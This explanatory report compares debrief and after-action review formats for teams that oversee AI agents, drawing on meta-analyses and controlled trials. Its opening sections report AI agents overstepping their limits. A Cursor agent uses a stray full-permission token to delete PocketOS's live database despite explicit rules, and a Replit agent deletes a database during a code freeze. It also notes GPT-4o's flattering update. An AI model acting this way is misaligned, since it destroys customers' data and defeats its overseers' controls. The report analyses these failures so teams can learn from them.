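# Debriefing after AI agent failures: which review formats help teams learn

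## Debriefs, incidents and near misses: the terms and the setting

A debrief is a structured, non-punitive discussion of a specific event, meant to help people do better next time. The US Army made the format standard under the name "after-action review", and other names include huddle, hot-wash and post mortem. Hospitals, airlines and fire services also hold debriefs, as Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues describe in *Debriefs* (2018). Companies that run AI agents now have their own events to review. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code terminal, so unlike a plain chatbot, it can act on its wrong answers.

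In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never touch. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem, found an access token (a string of characters that proves permission to act) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume holding the live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Some rental firms could not find the records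 of customers who had arrived to collect a car.

Early explanations of the failure differed. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent what had happened, it apologized and admitted to guessing. Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protection for them. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. The size of the loss was also unclear at first. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists all the backups as deleted. But in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered all the data.

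An agent's overseeing team is the people who configure, supervise and answer for it. After a weekend like that one, the team has to decide what to review together, and with what evidence, so that the next agent does not repeat the failure. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a similar failure, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze.

### What counts as a debrief

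Four elements separate a debrief from other kinds of feedback.

- **Active self-learning.** The participants work out for themselves what happened and what to do about it. If a coach simply tells a team how to improve, that is not a debrief, however good the advice.
- **Developmental intent.** The purpose is to improve, and nobody's pay or position depends on what comes out. This excludes performance appraisals.
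- **Specific events.** The group discusses a particular flight, shift or deletion. This excludes 360-degree feedback, in which colleagues rate a person's general competence.
- **Several information sources.** Either several team members give their accounts, or one person's account meets an outside source such as an observer or a video. A private diary does not qualify.

Crane's post about the deletion was not a debrief, although it described a specific event at length and in detail. He wrote it alone, for the public, and mentioned in it that he had contacted legal counsel.

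Developmental intent is required because a debrief depends on what people are willing to tell each other. Research on appraisals has found that people rate performance less accurately when they know that administrative decisions will follow from the ratings. People who fear punishment also become defensive and share less, so a punitive debrief gathers less evidence.

That willingness is close to what psychologists call psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. In a case like PocketOS's, it would show in something as small as whether the person who created the token felt able to mention it.

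### The Army's review and its questions

Morrison and Meliza, in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (1999), trace the after action review to an older practice that the Army wanted to copy and another that it wanted to get rid of. The first was the group interview used by the military historian S. L. A. Marshall. During the Second World War, he found that official records were not enough to reconstruct a battle, so he gathered the soldiers straight after the fighting and questioned them together. By the end of the war, he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in the European theatre alone.

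In training exercises before the 1970s, human umpires judged who had won a mock battle by weighing factors such as numbers, speed and how much noise the attackers made. Well after the exercise, the senior umpire gave a "performance critique", lecturing the soldiers on their mistakes. The soldiers often resented the lecture and doubted the verdict, and by the early 1970s a consensus was forming that critiques did more harm than good.

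Better evidence made a different kind of session possible. In an exercise system that the Army introduced in 1973, each rifle had a telescope and each helmet had a number. A soldier who could read an opponent's number fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. A controller on the other side then declared that opponent a casualty, which left much less to argue about. During early trials of such systems, participants voluntarily gathered to piece together what had happened. Army researchers developed the first after-action reviews around these exercises in the mid-1970s.

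An objective record is evidence of an event that does not depend on memory, such as video, instrument data or system logs. A facilitator guides a debrief by asking questions and keeping order. In the Army, the facilitator is typically a trainer who watched the exercise but does not belong to the unit, and the soldiers have to reach their own conclusions. In a self-led debrief, the participants run the session themselves, with or without a written guide.

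The Army's questions are what happened, why it happened and how the unit can improve. Reviews at its Combat Training Center put another question first, as Allen and colleagues describe: what did the unit intend to accomplish? NHS England (2022), which runs the health service in England, uses a similar set of four:

1. What was expected?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why was there a difference?
4. What has been learnt?

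For a team that has to act on the answers, the last question comes down to what to change.

Morrison and Meliza give a fictional example of how the questions work in sequence. A tank platoon fails to provide covering fire for a second platoon, which the enemy destroys as it crosses open ground. The company first establishes that its plan implied the first platoon would already be in position to fire. It then finds that this platoon arrived late, and can look for better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement. If the discussion had opened with "why did you not fire?", the company might have examined only what the gunners did.

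People can disagree about whether an AI agent caused an incident at all. In October 2026 a Swedish television series lost its finished edit weeks before release. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4, the broadcaster that had commissioned the series, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not to AI. There is little use in asking why an agent deleted the edit until someone has established whether one did.

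### Counselling, appraisal and investigation

In psychology, "debriefing" can also refer to critical incident stress debriefing, which is meant to help people cope with an emotionally difficult event. Hospitals sometimes offer it to staff. Its aim is participants' wellbeing, so evidence for or against it doesn't show whether reviews improve a team's performance. An engineer who has just seen a customer database lost may also need this kind of support, separately from the review.

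A debrief reviews an event, whereas an appraisal judges a person, usually over a long period, and informs a decision about that person. A manager who uses a debrief to collect material for an annual review has turned it into an appraisal.

The line between a debrief and a formal investigation is harder to draw, because both ask what happened and why. The main difference is that investigators gather evidence and reach conclusions about an event, often one they had no part in, whereas in a debrief the participants do this themselves. A debrief can sometimes replace an investigation. Under NHS England's 2022 framework, healthcare organisations can respond to a patient safety incident with an after-action review instead of an investigation, and for many of them this has become the most common response, according to HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England. However, HSSIB's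 *What is After Action Review?* links poorly conducted reviews to increased blame.

AI agents also give investigators the advantage of access to information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that the companies that develop and deploy agents retain detailed information and give it to incident investigators on request. A team holding its own debrief has only the records it kept. The most useful of these is usually the transcript, the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs in one run. It is the closest equivalent an agent has to the numbered helmets.

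### Incidents, near misses and effect sizes

In this report, an incident is an event in which an agent's action or inaction caused harm or an unauthorised effect. This is a little wider than the definition from Ezell and colleagues, who require direct or indirect harm. In the OECD definition they quote, the harms are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The wider definition is more useful for a team's own reviews because the team would want to know how an agent gained access to a setting it had no permission to change, even if the change harmed nobody.

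A near miss is an event that would have become an incident if a safeguard, a person or luck had not stopped it. The OECD's term "hazard" is broader and covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A forgotten token with full permissions is a hazard while it remains on the disk. A near miss occurs only when something happens, such as an agent picking up the token, and an incident is averted.

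The PocketOS case shows that the same bad conduct by an agent can lead to either an incident or a near miss. At the time, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through Railway's programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. If the 48-hour delay had applied to both, the agent could have taken exactly the same steps and the result might have been a near miss that PocketOS's customers never noticed.

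One statistical term is also necessary, because researchers use it to express how much debriefs help. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average with debriefs − average without debriefs) / standard deviation

If teams with debriefs average 70 points on a task, teams without them average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average team with debriefs does better than about 69 per cent of the teams without. The "25%" improvement that Allen and colleagues quote for well-conducted debriefs is this kind of gain in rank, from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, not a 25% higher score.

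### Who can learn from an agent's failure

When a surgical team reviews an operation, the people who performed it learn from the review. After an AI agent fails, the team overseeing it can learn from the failure, or the lessons can be built into the configured system around the model or into the model itself.

In a debrief, the team overseeing an agent can find out what the agent can reach, which credentials have been left in files, and which of the team's beliefs about the setup were wrong. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected," and a debrief is a good place to examine a belief like that.

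The configured system is everything around the model that people can edit without retraining it: instructions, permissions, tools and tests. It also includes what Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, the code that passes text into and out of the model and connects it to its tools. This system "learns" only in the sense that somebody changes it, but the change stays in place even if nobody remembers the reason. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through its programming interface. That is a corrective action, a change made because of a review. A complete corrective action also has an owner and a test of whether it worked. Adding an instruction would have been a weaker remedy, since the agent deleted the volume despite the explicit safety rules Crane had already configured.

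Often no single team controls this whole system. PocketOS could write project rules and choose its tokens, while Cursor's maker controlled the agent product and Railway controlled the deletion command. Responsibility for even one part, such as the token, can be shared. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path led to a token with too much access. PocketOS could learn to pick a narrower token and Railway to redesign the setup process.

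The model is the hardest of the three to change. Ezell and colleagues count training data and learning methods among the possible causes of an incident, and usually only the developer can alter those. A customer can report a failure to the developer and hope that a later version behaves better, but even the developer may struggle to explain what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Afterwards the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

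The agent's apology to Crane did none of this. It was text in one session, and later sessions start without such text unless somebody stores it and supplies it to them. If the team saved the starting point, it can run the agent again from there, which it could not do with a human performer. This is called a replay, and it lets the team see how often the behaviour recurs and what changes it.

The research on debriefs applies most directly to how well people set up an agent, and only indirectly to what the agent does. The studies measured people who reviewed their own performance and then performed again. An agent may keep no memory of its failure, but the people who wrote the rules, issued the token and decided which actions needed approval will do that work again with the next agent.

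## What the pooled studies show about debriefs and later performance

Most of the evidence that debriefs improve performance comes from two meta-analyses. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many studies to a common scale, here d, and average them, giving more weight to studies with larger samples. They can then group the studies by a feature, such as whether the debriefs had a facilitator, and compare each group's average.

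In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) selected 31 studies from 1,561 references. The studies contained 46 separate samples, with a total of 2,136 teams and individuals, and the average effect was d = 0.67. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of d = 0.79.

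Both effects are large for a training method. Keiser and Arthur note that theirs is bigger than some of the largest effects that Arthur and other colleagues reported for training methods in 2003. But the two papers disagree about which kinds of debrief work best, so a team could cite one paper to justify using a facilitator and the other to justify not using one.

### How large the average effect is

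Three of the 46 samples in the 2013 paper had very large effect sizes of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. Taken literally, an effect of 4.71 would put the average debriefed participant above all but about one in a million of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the three studies' methods or subjects that explained these results. They kept the three in their main analysis because the overall pattern was the same either way, and also reported figures without them.

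The average effect in that second set is 0.54. The three samples contain only 110 of the 2,136 units (about 5%) but account for roughly a fifth of the headline effect, so 0.54 is the safer figure for planning.

The results of the remaining studies also vary much less. Sampling error, the random scatter that small samples produce, accounts for 79% of the variation between them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimate that 80% of the true effects lie between 0.35 and 0.73. Effects vary more for debriefs in which a team tried to improve its performance as a team. Without outliers, the average for these debriefs is 0.45, and the estimated range for 80% of true effects is 0.00 to 0.90. The benefit of a team debrief apparently ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, which is a reason to care about the format.

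The higher average in the 2021 paper does not mean that debriefs have improved, because the two papers counted different outcomes. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only measures of performance. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a 2021 research summary for child welfare agencies, Keiser and Arthur also counted knowledge, attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, and processes such as communication and teamwork. People can enjoy a debrief and feel more confident afterward without doing their job any better.

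The measured benefit of debriefs may depend on how performance is assessed. In the 2013 paper, studies that relied on subjective ratings, some of them participants' ratings of themselves, had an average effect of 1.07, while studies with objective measures, such as simulator scores, averaged 0.58. Raters who know which teams held a debrief may expect those teams to do better and score them higher. The objective figure is more relevant to a team that wants fewer agent failures.

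### What "25%" refers to

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe d = 0.67 as a 25% improvement, and other writers quote the percentage far more freely than the d. The figure is a gain in rank, from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. For scores that follow a bell curve, the share of the comparison group below the average debriefed participant is Φ(d), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d:

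Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75

0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25

The same subtraction produces the other percentages in the paper's tables, converting effect sizes of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.20 to 10%, 27% and 38%. The headline figure would be 21% without the outliers, and Keiser and Arthur's 0.79 would be about 29%.

A randomly chosen debriefed team would outperform a randomly chosen comparison team about 68 times in 100 if d = 0.67, and about 65 times in 100 if d = 0.54.

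The change in output is a different quantity, and it depends on how much teams vary to begin with:

proportional change in output = d × (standard deviation / average)

If support teams close an average of 100 tickets a week, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations amounts to 6.7 more tickets, or about 7%. If the standard deviation is 40, the same effect amounts to about 27%. Output would rise by 25% only if the standard deviation were about 37% of the average, and there is no evidence in the pooled data that this is typical.

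The confusion starts in the 2013 paper, where a table note defines the column as "percentage increase in performance associated with using a debrief". Later authors have taken that definition literally. Muñoz and colleagues (2022), who study how trainees keep their skills, cite a 25% performance improvement over control conditions. Choy, Anania and colleagues (2022), in *What's My Status?*, a paper on debriefs in naval aviation training, write that an effective debrief can raise performance by "up to 25%", treating the average as a maximum.

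On its website, Afterburner, a company that promotes debriefing to corporate teams, cites Tannenbaum and Cerasoli for a 23% boost from rudimentary debriefs, 38% from structured ones and an additional 27% from a third-party facilitator. In the 2013 tables, 23% is the figure for debriefs without multimedia aids, and 38% is the figure for team debriefs that researchers judged by team performance. The 27% is the total effect of facilitated debriefs, so it can't be added to the other figures.

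### Comparing formats

Several of the format comparisons in the 2013 paper change considerably when the three outliers are removed. The figures in each cell below follow the order given in the first column.

| Comparison | Samples | d, all samples | d, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator / no facilitator | 34 / 2 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.25 |
| Multimedia aids / none | 33 / 6 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
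| High / moderate structure | 13 / 18 | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.54 |
| Team-focused debrief, measured on team / on individuals | 10 / 6 | 1.20 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.41 |
| Simulated / real task | 40 / 6 | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.56 |

Sample counts refer to the full set. Some rows add up to fewer than 46 because many studies did not report the feature, or because the comparison covers only some of the samples.

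All of these comparisons are between studies. Nobody assigned the 34 facilitated samples to have a facilitator and the other two to go without, so the facilitated studies may also have had better equipment, harder tasks or less experienced participants. Any of those could produce a difference that looks like an effect of facilitation. The same caution applies to Keiser and Arthur's findings on format, although they had more studies.

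### Facilitators

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli expected facilitators to help because a good one steers the group towards the right questions and away from irrelevant detail, draws out people who have not spoken, and ensures that the group sets usable goals. They counted a debrief as facilitated if a knowledgeable, impartial person organised and ran it. These debriefs were about three times as effective as the rest, with an effect of 0.75 compared with 0.25.

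That ratio is very weak evidence. The 0.25 comes from two samples with 53 units between them. All three outliers were in the facilitated group, and without them its average drops to 0.53. Ten further samples, in which it was unclear whether anyone had facilitated, averaged 0.55. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli wrote that they had too few unfacilitated debriefs to settle the question.

Keiser and Arthur found that the value of a facilitator depended on who was debriefing and what material they had to review. The most effective combinations were self-led debriefs aimed at a team's performance and self-led debriefs that used an objective record. For individuals working on their own performance, QIC-WD reports that sessions led by an expert in the subject did better than self-led ones.

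A plausible explanation for the split is that team members can correct and prompt each other, which does part of a facilitator's job, while someone reviewing a solo performance has nobody else's account to compare with their own. Choy and colleagues note that removing the instructor also removes expertise, a second assessment of the performance, and somebody who kept track of what happened. They also cite earlier research in which self-assessments matched objective measures only moderately well. A recording can replace the instructor's memory and some of their judgement, which would explain why self-led debriefs work best with a recording.

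If the effect of facilitation changes direction between teams and individuals, the overall average depends on the mix of studies. Suppose self-led debriefs beat facilitated ones by 0.2 for teams and trail them by 0.2 for individuals. A pool that is two-thirds individuals would show facilitated debriefs ahead by about 0.07, and a pool that is two-thirds teams would show them behind by the same amount. The 2013 pool had 23 samples of individuals and 16 of teams, but only two samples were unfacilitated, which was too few to test for such a reversal.

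Even the 2021 findings get simplified when others cite them. Choy and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that combining expert guidance with structured discussion has worked particularly well in the military. Both readings can be right, since the result for one sector can differ from the result for teams in general. But the evidence doesn't support a blanket rule for or against facilitators, and reviews of healthcare simulation have likewise found little evidence that debriefs work better with or without one.

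The people overseeing an AI agent usually work as a team and may have a full transcript, so their situation resembles the ones in which self-led debriefs did best. But most of the pooled studies took place in training, where mistakes cost no money and probably threatened nobody's job, so they don't show whether an outsider would help engineers speak freely when their company has just lost a database.

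### Recorded evidence

The two papers seem to disagree most directly about objective records. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli expected video and similar aids to help by letting participants examine what happened in more detail, but they found no meaningful gain (0.66 with aids, 0.62 without). With outliers removed, debriefs without aids did slightly better. Keiser and Arthur, by contrast, name objective review media as one of only two features that consistently made debriefs more effective.

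The earlier paper compared 33 samples that used aids with only six, totalling 145 units, that did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also suggested that aids might have made little difference because researchers tend to take unusual care over the debriefs they study, and a well-designed, well-facilitated session may have less need of a video.

That reason fits the later findings fairly well. According to QIC-WD, records mattered less when an expert led an individual's debrief. At least 34 of the 46 samples in the 2013 paper had a facilitator and half involved individuals, so many of those samples probably came from settings where a recording adds least.

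In a third pooled analysis, this one of healthcare simulation, Cheng and colleagues found limited evidence that debriefs with video produce outcomes similar to those without it. According to *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, a report of a trial in neonatal resuscitation training, their review included 108 comparisons of debriefing with no debriefing and found positive effects on every knowledge and skill outcome. Cheng and colleagues also noted that studies usually describe their debriefs incompletely. This affects every comparison of formats, because an analysis can't include features that the studies didn't report.

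Technology is common in these studies, but it is often used for something other than the debrief. Keiser examined 113 debriefs from 91 studies for *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*. In 92% of them, technology helped participants perform the task itself, as a flight simulator does.

None of this research quite matches the situation of a team reviewing an agent's failure. A nurse or a tank commander remembers the event, so a video supplements that memory. When an agent deletes a storage volume in nine seconds, the people responsible may not have been watching, and without the log they would have little to discuss except the agent's own account. The record probably matters more for teams reviewing agents than the pooled averages suggest, though this is an inference, and neither meta-analysis measured it.

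### Structure

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli defined a highly structured debrief as one that follows a protocol with exact questions and procedures. A moderately structured debrief has specific goals but gives the group some freedom in how to reach them. The two researchers thought structure would help because participants wouldn't have to manage the conversation and would be more likely to share information that only they had.

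The averages were 0.69 for high structure, 0.54 for moderate structure and 0.32 for none, which is the expected order. But the last figure comes from a single study, and the paper had no data on debriefs with low structure. Without the outliers, high and moderate structure are almost equal, at 0.56 and 0.54. The 2013 data therefore give no good reason to prefer a script over a clear set of goals, and they provide little evidence on whether a group can do without either.

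Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured debriefs were more effective than less structured ones in the military, but about equally effective in healthcare. QIC-WD summarizes this as advice that structure is not important, which omits the military result. Structure may help more in the military because units have used debriefs for decades and are better at running a fixed protocol, or it may help because their exercises have clearer stages for a protocol to follow. There is little evidence for either explanation.

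For software teams, which belong to neither sector, a short list of fixed questions is a reasonable choice, mainly because it takes little effort and because less structured debriefs have not produced better results in studies that compared the two.

### Matching the debrief to the measure

The other feature Keiser and Arthur found consistently helpful is alignment to the individual or the team. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had divided alignment into three parts: who participates, whose performance the debrief aims to improve, and whose performance researchers measure. A debrief is fully aligned if, for example, a whole team discusses how it works together and researchers then score the team.

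In the 2013 paper, measuring performance at the level the debrief was meant to improve appeared to matter more than any other feature. For teams that tried to improve as teams, the effect was 1.20 when researchers measured team performance and 0.41 when they measured individuals. However, two of the three outliers were among the ten samples behind the 1.20. Without them, the effect is 0.55 across eight samples, and the advantage over the six samples that measured individuals shrinks from 0.79 to a modest 0.14.

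Debriefs had an effect size of 0.71 for individual participants when they were aimed at the individual (0.56 after trimming) and 0.39 when they were aimed at improving a team. The 0.39 figure comes from two samples with 42 people.

Part of the alignment effect also comes from how performance is measured rather than from the debrief itself. If a crew spends 20 minutes discussing how its members hand over tasks, the crew may well become faster without any member scoring higher on a test of individual skill. A researcher who used only the individual test would find that the debrief had little effect.

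This still has a practical use. If a team reviews an incident and concludes that engineers were approving an agent's permissions without telling one another, how the team handles the next several approvals will be a much better measure of improvement than a quiz on permission settings.

### How well the averages apply to working teams

Only six of the 46 samples in the 2013 paper came from real tasks, and those six covered 348 units. The rest came from simulations. The effect in real settings was 0.56. None of the outliers came from those settings, so the figure is the same in the trimmed data, slightly above the 0.53 for simulations. These results give no sign that debriefs stop working outside training, but six samples are weak evidence. QIC-WD likewise notes that most of the rigorous studies in the 2021 paper took place in training.

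Simulations also differ from incidents in how soon participants can try again. In a typical training study, participants perform a task, discuss it and soon perform a similar one. The studies in the 2013 paper averaged 3.28 debriefs of about 18 minutes each. A team whose agent has wiped a database hopes it never happens again, so the team gets one debrief and no quick second attempt.

It is also unclear how much of the gain the debriefs caused. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared participants only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The other 17 had a separate control group, but researchers often did not assign participants at random, so the teams that got debriefs may have been better to begin with.

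Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar effects in the two study designs, 0.63 for before-and-after comparisons and 0.72 for comparisons with a control group. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the control groups practiced too. But extra attention might explain some of it, because the control groups received no treatment and the debriefed participants spent more time thinking about the task. Another use of that time might also have helped.

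Missing studies could inflate the average too, because researchers are less likely to publish a result of no effect. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found only two unpublished studies, which had an average effect of 0.77 and so showed no sign of this bias. They also calculated that it would take 108 undiscovered studies with null results to bring their estimate below 0.20, but only 16 to bring it below 0.50. We can therefore be much more confident that debriefs help than about how much they help.

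Session length did not explain much either. Across the 17 samples in the 2013 paper that reported it, its correlation with effect size was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Keiser and Arthur's analysis, sessions of more than 20 minutes worked better for individuals than for teams.

### Pooled research since 2021

Keiser and Arthur (2022), in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*, examined which kinds of tasks and training strengthen or weaken the effect of a debrief. Tasks differ in how much people can learn from them on their own. A soldier on a navigation exercise finds out whether the unit reached its destination. A pharmacy student who has practised talking with a patient about suicidal thoughts may leave with little idea of how it went, and so has more to gain from a discussion.

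Newer pooled studies have mostly addressed related questions. *Effects of Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation on Nursing Students' Learning Outcomes* (2026) combined seven studies of practical skills and split them by whether the training included a debrief. The training's effect was 0.57 with a debrief and 0.44 without, but the 95% confidence interval for the 0.57 estimate ran from −1.24 to 2.38. That range includes both large harm and large benefit, so the result neither supports nor undermines the earlier meta-analyses.

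Two meta-analyses examined team reflexivity, the extent to which a team reflects on how it works. Leblanc, Harvey and Rousseau (2024), in *A meta-analysis of team reflexivity*, covered both what encourages reflexivity and what results from it. Yin, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team reflexivity and team resources development*, found that reflexivity had at least moderate positive correlations with task performance, creativity and innovation. The correlation with task performance was stronger in more collectivist cultures and in cultures that accept hierarchy more readily.

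Yin and colleagues also tested how reflection might lead to better results. Teams' use of the resources they already had better explained the link between reflection and task performance, while their development of new resources, including shared knowledge and members' willingness to speak up, better explained the link with creativity. These findings are correlational, so a team that is already performing well may simply have more time to reflect.

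## Controlled experiments on who leads, what record is used and what is discussed

In a controlled experiment, researchers assign teams to different debrief formats, ideally at random, so a later difference between the groups is more likely to come from the format than it is in the pooled comparisons. Experiments have tested who leads a debrief, what record the group looks at and what it discusses. Most are small, and many found no significant difference between formats, which does not prove that the formats are equally good.

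### Self-led debriefs with and without a guide

*Helping Teams to Help Themselves* (Eddy, Tannenbaum and Mathieu, 2013) compared two levels of written help for teams that run their own debriefs. The study involved 174 business students in 35 teams, each of which worked through four business cases over ten weeks in a strategic management course. According to *After Action Reviews in Teams* (Mete, 2020), the "unguided" teams received an instruction sheet that suggested discussing what had gone well and what needed to change. The "guided" teams used an online tool that took them through specific aspects of their teamwork.

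The guided teams worked together better. Teams that worked together better also performed better, and their members were keener on teamwork and readier for it afterwards. The evidence that the guide improved performance is therefore indirect. The 35 teams were also not fully independent of each other. Eddy and colleagues randomly assigned whole class sections, of which there were only nine, so one unusually good teacher could have influenced several teams.

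### Facilitators and self-led groups

Most experiments that compare facilitators with self-led groups come from medical simulation, where trained facilitators are a large part of the cost. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* (Sohlin, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, which trained 12 pairs, each a trainee doctor and a nurse, at a hospital in Copenhagen. After a shared lecture and workshop, every pair treated four critically ill virtual children, with conditions such as sepsis and anaphylaxis. Each scenario took 15 to 20 minutes, followed by a debrief of about 20 minutes.

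The researchers randomly assigned half of the pairs to an experienced facilitator. The other half ran their own debriefs from the same written script, so the comparison tests the effect of the facilitator with the structure held constant. Each pair handled a simulated emergency on a mannequin a week before the training and a month after it. Two raters who did not know which group a pair belonged to scored the videos. Two of the facilitated pairs dropped out because of illness, leaving four facilitated pairs and six self-guided ones at follow-up.

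Both groups improved, with no statistically significant differences between them. On a teamwork scale from 0 to 10, the facilitated pairs gained 1.2 points and the self-guided pairs gained 1.4. Scores on a checklist for assessing the patient rose by 0.5 in each group, on a scale from 0 to 3. The facilitated pairs became 100 seconds faster at critical actions such as giving oxygen, and the self-guided pairs became 145 seconds faster.

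Participants nevertheless rated the facilitated debriefs higher, at 6.3 out of 7 against 4.9 for the self-guided ones. The difference was significant but hard to interpret. The researchers had replaced "the facilitator" with "we" in the self-guided group's questionnaire, so these participants were rating themselves. Sohlin and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a lack of confidence in running a debrief rather than less learning.

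### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

In this trial, the estimated difference in teamwork gains, facilitated minus self-guided, was −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 0.7. Roughly, the data are reasonably compatible with any true difference in that range, including an advantage of up to 0.7 points for facilitation, so the trial does not show that facilitators are unnecessary.

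In that range, a facilitator could do anything from reducing a pair's improvement by 1.1 points to increasing it by 0.7. The self-guided pairs gained only 1.4 points, so another 0.7 would increase their gain by half. Scores had a standard deviation of about one point before the training, so 0.7 points is also an effect size of roughly 0.7, about as large as the average benefit that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found for holding a debrief at all. The trial cannot rule out a benefit of that size from a facilitator, or a substantial effect in the opposite direction.

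To show that self-led debriefs are about as good, researchers need a different test. They choose the largest loss they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and check whether the interval excludes any larger loss. With a margin of 0.5 points, the self-led format would fail this test even though it came out slightly ahead on average, because the interval extends to a facilitator advantage of 0.7 points.

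A bigger trial could settle the question. A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many pairs, about 40 at follow-up, would roughly halve its width. If the estimate stayed at −0.2, the interval would run from about −0.65 to 0.25, and the self-led format would pass the non-inferiority test. But such trials are hard to organise. Sohlin and colleagues needed 12 meetings and 182 emails to schedule their 12 pairs, and then rescheduled each pair three times on average. They call their study a pilot and state that it was too small to test non-inferiority.

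### When self-led debriefs work and when they fall short

Many of the trials are weak, which limits what combining them can show. Kumar and Somerville (2024), in *Exploring in-person self-led debriefings for groups of learners in simulation-based education*, reviewed 18 studies and assessed the quality of each. They could confirm sound randomisation in only one of nine randomised comparisons, a 2013 trial by Boet and colleagues. In six of the nine, the assessors were not blind to the type of debrief. The Boet trial met all five quality criteria. It compared within-team debriefs with instructor-led ones, and Sohlin and colleagues cite it as evidence of comparable outcomes.

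Kumar and Somerville conclude that a self-led debrief is better than none. They also conclude that it may match a facilitated one for qualified professionals and for people who have been through debriefs before. Some of the evidence favours a combination, in which the group talks first and a facilitator joins later or leads another session. (The review covers only healthcare staff and students, and all 18 studies come from wealthy countries.)

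Self-led debriefs did worse than facilitated ones in some studies, and these results suggest where the format is weaker. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education*, describe a study in which nursing students performed better after facilitated debriefs, and both students and teachers preferred them. In other studies, learners who debriefed themselves did worse at cardiopulmonary resuscitation or improved less at keyhole suturing. The two formats produced equivalent results for inserting an intravenous line and diagnosing heart murmurs.

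The main danger, Kumar and colleagues argue, is that learners can't correct an error they don't recognise. A group may agree on a wrong explanation and leave more confident in it than before. The risk is higher for novices and for groups reviewing a complicated event, where the conversation can easily stay superficial. To reduce it, Kumar and colleagues recommend giving self-led groups a demonstration or written guideline of good practice to check themselves against. They also suggest training people to debrief before they have to do it alone.

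Experience of debriefing seems to matter separately from experience of the job. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which paramedic students who had spent little time with real patients but a lot in simulations could still take part effectively in self-led debriefs. If the same holds for software teams, senior engineers who have never sat through a proper debrief may need a facilitator for the first few, while a more junior team that debriefs every month may not. This is an extrapolation, but acting on it requires little commitment, since an organisation can withdraw the facilitator once the team has learned the routine.

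### Recordings and memory

According to the American Institutes for Research's *Post-Training Feedback*, debriefs work best when they use specific examples of good and bad performance, whoever leads the session. This is one reason many training simulators have recording equipment. However, people can also supply examples from memory, and experiments have not shown that recordings work better.

Villado and Arthur (2013), in *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, divided 188 people into 47 teams of four and had them practise a mentally demanding task. Some teams reviewed their performance using a recording, some relied on memory, and some held no review. The teams that held reviews performed better than those that didn't. They also had more confidence in the team, communicated more openly and were more cohesive, though they knew no more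 facts about the task. Teams that used recordings did not differ significantly from teams that relied on memory on any of these five measures.

As with the Copenhagen trial, the small sample limits what we can conclude. The experiment had 47 teams in three groups, or about 16 per group. If researchers compare one score per team, a sample that size gives them an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. Recordings could improve scores by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be useful, and the experiment would probably miss it. In the 2021 meta-analysis that Arthur later co-wrote with Keiser, objective records did make debriefs more effective.

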